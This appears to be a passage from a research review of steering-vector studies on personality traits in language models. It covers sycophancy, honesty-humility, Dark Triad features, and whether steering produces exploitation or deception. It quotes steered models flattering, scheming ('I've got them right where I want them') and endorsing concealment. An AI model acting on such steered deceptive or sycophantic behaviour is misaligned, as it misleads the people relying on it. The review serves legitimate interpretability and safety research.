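The vectors don't reproduce the human structure of honesty-humility. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for fairness and greed avoidance were almost unrelated (a cosine of 0.02), although both are facets of honesty-humility in people. The vector for insincerity was closest to the one for going along with people to be liked (0.54), and no two facets of honesty-humility were that close. This fits the suspicion that a chatbot's flattery and its eagerness to please are hard to tell apart.

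Some of the separation is by design, because the researchers told Claude to keep neighbouring traits out of each situation. The examples of unfairness, for instance, were not supposed to involve a love of luxury. But they gave a similar instruction to keep insincerity and the wish to be liked apart, and those vectors still overlapped. A small cosine means that two vectors push the model in different directions. It doesn't show that the traits vary independently across a population of people or personas.

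To look for side effects, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with each trait's vector in situations written for other traits. The table shows how much the model's choices shifted between strong steering in one direction and strong steering in the other.

| Vector | Average size of the cosine with the trait's own vector | Change in choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The trait's own | 1 | 77.9 |
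| A similar trait's | 0.48 | 63.0 |
| A moderately related trait's | 0.14 | 28.0 |
| An almost unrelated trait's | 0.01 | 42.8 |
| A random direction | About 0 | 9.1 |

Vectors for almost unrelated traits still changed many choices. Random vectors of the same size had much less effect, so disturbing the model doesn't explain this on its own. The model's explanations suggest that different motives can lead to the same option. It left its recipes scattered under both the low organisation and sensation seeking vectors, in the first case because sorting them seemed unnecessary and in the second because searching for them was exciting. The riskier option was also always listed first, so a general shift towards the first option could explain some of the effect.

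Steering a model's patience could change how often it behaves dishonestly, even if the patience vector had a cosine of zero with every facet of honesty-humility. A researcher would therefore have to measure the side effects directly.

Counting a model's choices can also give a misleading measure of its honesty. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards insincerity with the vector built from responses, the model chose to give a professor honest feedback on a weak paper, but the feedback it wrote was shameless flattery that called the professor a genius. With the vector built from reasons, it chose the less honest option, praising the paper to secure a recommendation letter, and ended with "I've got them right where I want them".

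Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six HEXACO dimensions in four small models. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion. It was also associated with high honesty-humility, although HEXACO treats flattery as a sign of low sincerity. Jain and colleagues suspect that modesty is responsible. A simpler possibility is that the texts used to derive both vectors were polite. Such associations in text can make vectors overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, probably because writers often describe anxious people as distracted.

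Jain and colleagues also proposed combinations of personality facets that could produce sycophancy. In one, gentleness combined with a need for emotional support and low diligence produces passive agreement. In another, flexibility combined with sentimentality and low curiosity produces agreement. These are useful hypotheses for a gentle tutor, but the paper reports only preliminary comparisons between vectors for whole dimensions and includes no steering experiment.

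Researchers could use the facet vectors from *Your LLM, Your Style* to steer models in a game where they can lie. *Four Bridges* (2026) measures deception in a game with several agents, using a direction in Qwen3.6 27B that separates honest from dishonest activations. Replacing that direction with vectors for modesty and patience could show whether those traits affect lying, which steering honesty itself can't show.

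### Traits that a model already has

Gentleness is difficult to study by steering a model towards it. Zeng and colleagues made vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had gpt-oss-20b score the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if its score was at least 70 before steering and steering added no more than 10 points. Gentleness, patience and trustworthiness were natural in both models. Steering Qwen3 towards trustworthiness changed its trustworthiness score by 0.1 points. Steering gpt-oss towards sycophancy added 33 points to its sycophancy score, and steering Qwen3 towards hallucination added 39 points to its hallucination score.

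These models may already be about as gentle as the judge can detect, so making them gentler wouldn't show whether gentleness inflates feedback. A researcher would have to subtract the vector instead, and Zeng and colleagues only added theirs. But subtracting it would push the model away from its usual behaviour, and Izawa and colleagues found that text breaks down fastest in that direction.

The trait labels are also easy to misread. Zeng and colleagues define gentleness as a warm tone and careful, encouraging correction, while HEXACO gentleness is a reluctance to judge harshly. A tutor could correct every mistake warmly without inflating any marks. Their Big Five agreeableness covers warmth, trust and willingness to accommodate others, but not frankness or modesty. A judge that rates trustworthiness from the reply alone can assess how honest the reply sounds, but can't compare it with what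 the model believes.

Models also differ in how easily steering changes their traits. Steering worked on 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3, including sycophancy, but on only seven in gpt-oss. Gpt-oss refused to write the evil examples needed to make a vector, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a version of the model fine-tuned to be less ethical. This vector made the original model express evil, but the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards something harmful, then changed course. Most models in these steering experiments answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

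### Dark features and deception

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an antisocial trait inside a model leads to lying. Berg and Lulla gave 140 statements from Dark Triad questionnaires to Llama 3.3 70B. The model explained its view of each in two or three sentences, once as a Machiavellian character and once as a kind, honest one. They then chose the three sparse autoencoder features most characteristic of the Machiavellian answers, which were labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

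They strengthened these features and gave the model several tests. In one, the model responded to 12 new situations, such as selling a car with a hidden defect, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the darkest. For comparison, they steered with features found by searching the labels for words such as "Machiavellian", and tried a prompt describing a deeply Machiavellian person. The last two columns show how often the model endorsed harm in moral dilemmas where the harm did little good and where it did a lot.

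| Condition | 12 situations (1–5) | Short Dark Triad (1–5) | Callousness (1–5) | Harm, little good | Harm, much good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features, weight 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 18% | 40% |
| Dark features, weight 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 3.73 | 48% | 50% |
| Dark features, weight −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by keyword, weight 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 46% | 56% |
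| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 40% | 50% |

The dark features made the model's answers more callous, but its self-rated ability to recognise other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla point out that people high in dark traits also tend to understand others' feelings without sharing them.

Their headline effect size for the 12 situations is 10.6, which would be enormous in a study of people. It comes from

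$$d = \frac{2.15-1.38}{\sqrt{(0.09^2+0.05^2)/2}} \approx 10.6$$

This effect size is a shift of 0.77 points on a five-point scale, divided by the variation between five runs of the same model. The runs gave nearly identical answers, which makes the effect size large. The Machiavellian prompt has an effect size of 107 for the same reason. The shift is real for this model and these questions, but the effect size is not comparable to those from human studies, which normally divide by the variation between people.

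Two of Berg and Lulla's other conclusions don't fit their own figures. They argue that the features found by keyword changed only how the model described itself, but those features raised its endorsement of harm about as much as the dark features did. They also report that the three dark features had a larger effect combined than the sum of their separate effects. But the separate effects were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 points, which sum to 0.85, while the combined effect was 0.77.

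The model became more exploitative but no more deceptive, a finding that gives the paper its title. Berg and Lulla report these individual results for all three features at a weight of 0.4.

| Situation | Berg and Lulla's category | No steering | Dark features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage | Exploitation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Letting a beneficial misunderstanding persist | Exploitation | 2.0 | 3.6 |
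| Claiming credit for a team's work | Grandiosity | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Retaliating for a public insult | Aggression | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Letting a colleague take the blame | Deception | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hiding a car's defect from a buyer | Deception | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If exploitation and deception really were separate in this model, it would differ in an important way from people, for whom HEXACO counts willingness to deceive and willingness to exploit as parts of the same trait. This separation would also be strong evidence against a single dimension from good to bad.

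### Testing the deception result

This result depends heavily on how the cases were categorized. Most people would call it deceptive to let someone keep believing something false because it benefits you, or to take credit for other people's work. Hiding a car's defect can also mean just staying silent, so it is hard to see why that counts as deception and leaving a misunderstanding uncorrected doesn't. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. If these cases counted as deception, the result would be that steering increased some kinds of deception and not others.

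Both deception items also started at the bottom of the scale, where a small change in the model might not change its answer. The four items that rose most all started at 2. If the overall score is a plain average of the 12 items, the six items missing from the table started at about 1.1 on average and rose only to about 1.5. So most items near the bottom probably moved little, whether or not they involved deception. Items could still rise from the bottom, since one feature alone raised the answer about ignoring bullying from 1 to 2.

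Steering harder isn't an easy way around this. When Berg and Lulla turned up five features instead of three, the model gave usable answers to only three of the 12 items. A better measure would use the probability $p_k$ that the model gives each answer $k$, and calculate the expected answer:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Suppose steering raised the chance of answering 2 from almost zero to 10%, with 1 as the only other answer. More often than not, the model would still answer 1 in all five runs, but $E$ would rise from about 1.0 to 1.1.

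The same model that gave the two deception items the lowest possible answers under steering endorsed deception when a prompt gave it a Machiavellian character. Its answers under that prompt averaged 4.83, which is a total of 58 points out of 60. The ten other items can contribute at most 50, so the two deception items must have totalled at least 8 out of 10.

Berg and Lulla's other evidence is a sender–receiver task, in which the model gave the same answers in every condition. This task can't show that steering leaves deception unchanged, because the model kept recommending option B even when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options. An honest sender would have changed its recommendation after the swap, and so would a consistent liar. Whether the model lied therefore depended on which option had the better payoff. Even the Machiavellian prompt had no effect on its answers.

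The tests also involved little behaviour. The standard instructions told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should answer with a single digit. Even its answers about exploitation are closer to statements of what it would do than to observed behaviour.

These three features may have been too weak, or too loosely related to lying, to change two answers that started at the bottom of the scale. This seems more likely than Berg and Lulla's suggestion that safety training protected the model more thoroughly against deception than against exploitation. Their explanation is possible, since developers do train models to be truthful, but a short prompt still produced very deceptive answers to the same two questions. Lulla's earlier fine-tuned models also told more self-serving lies in a sender–receiver task, though damage from the training may explain some of that increase.
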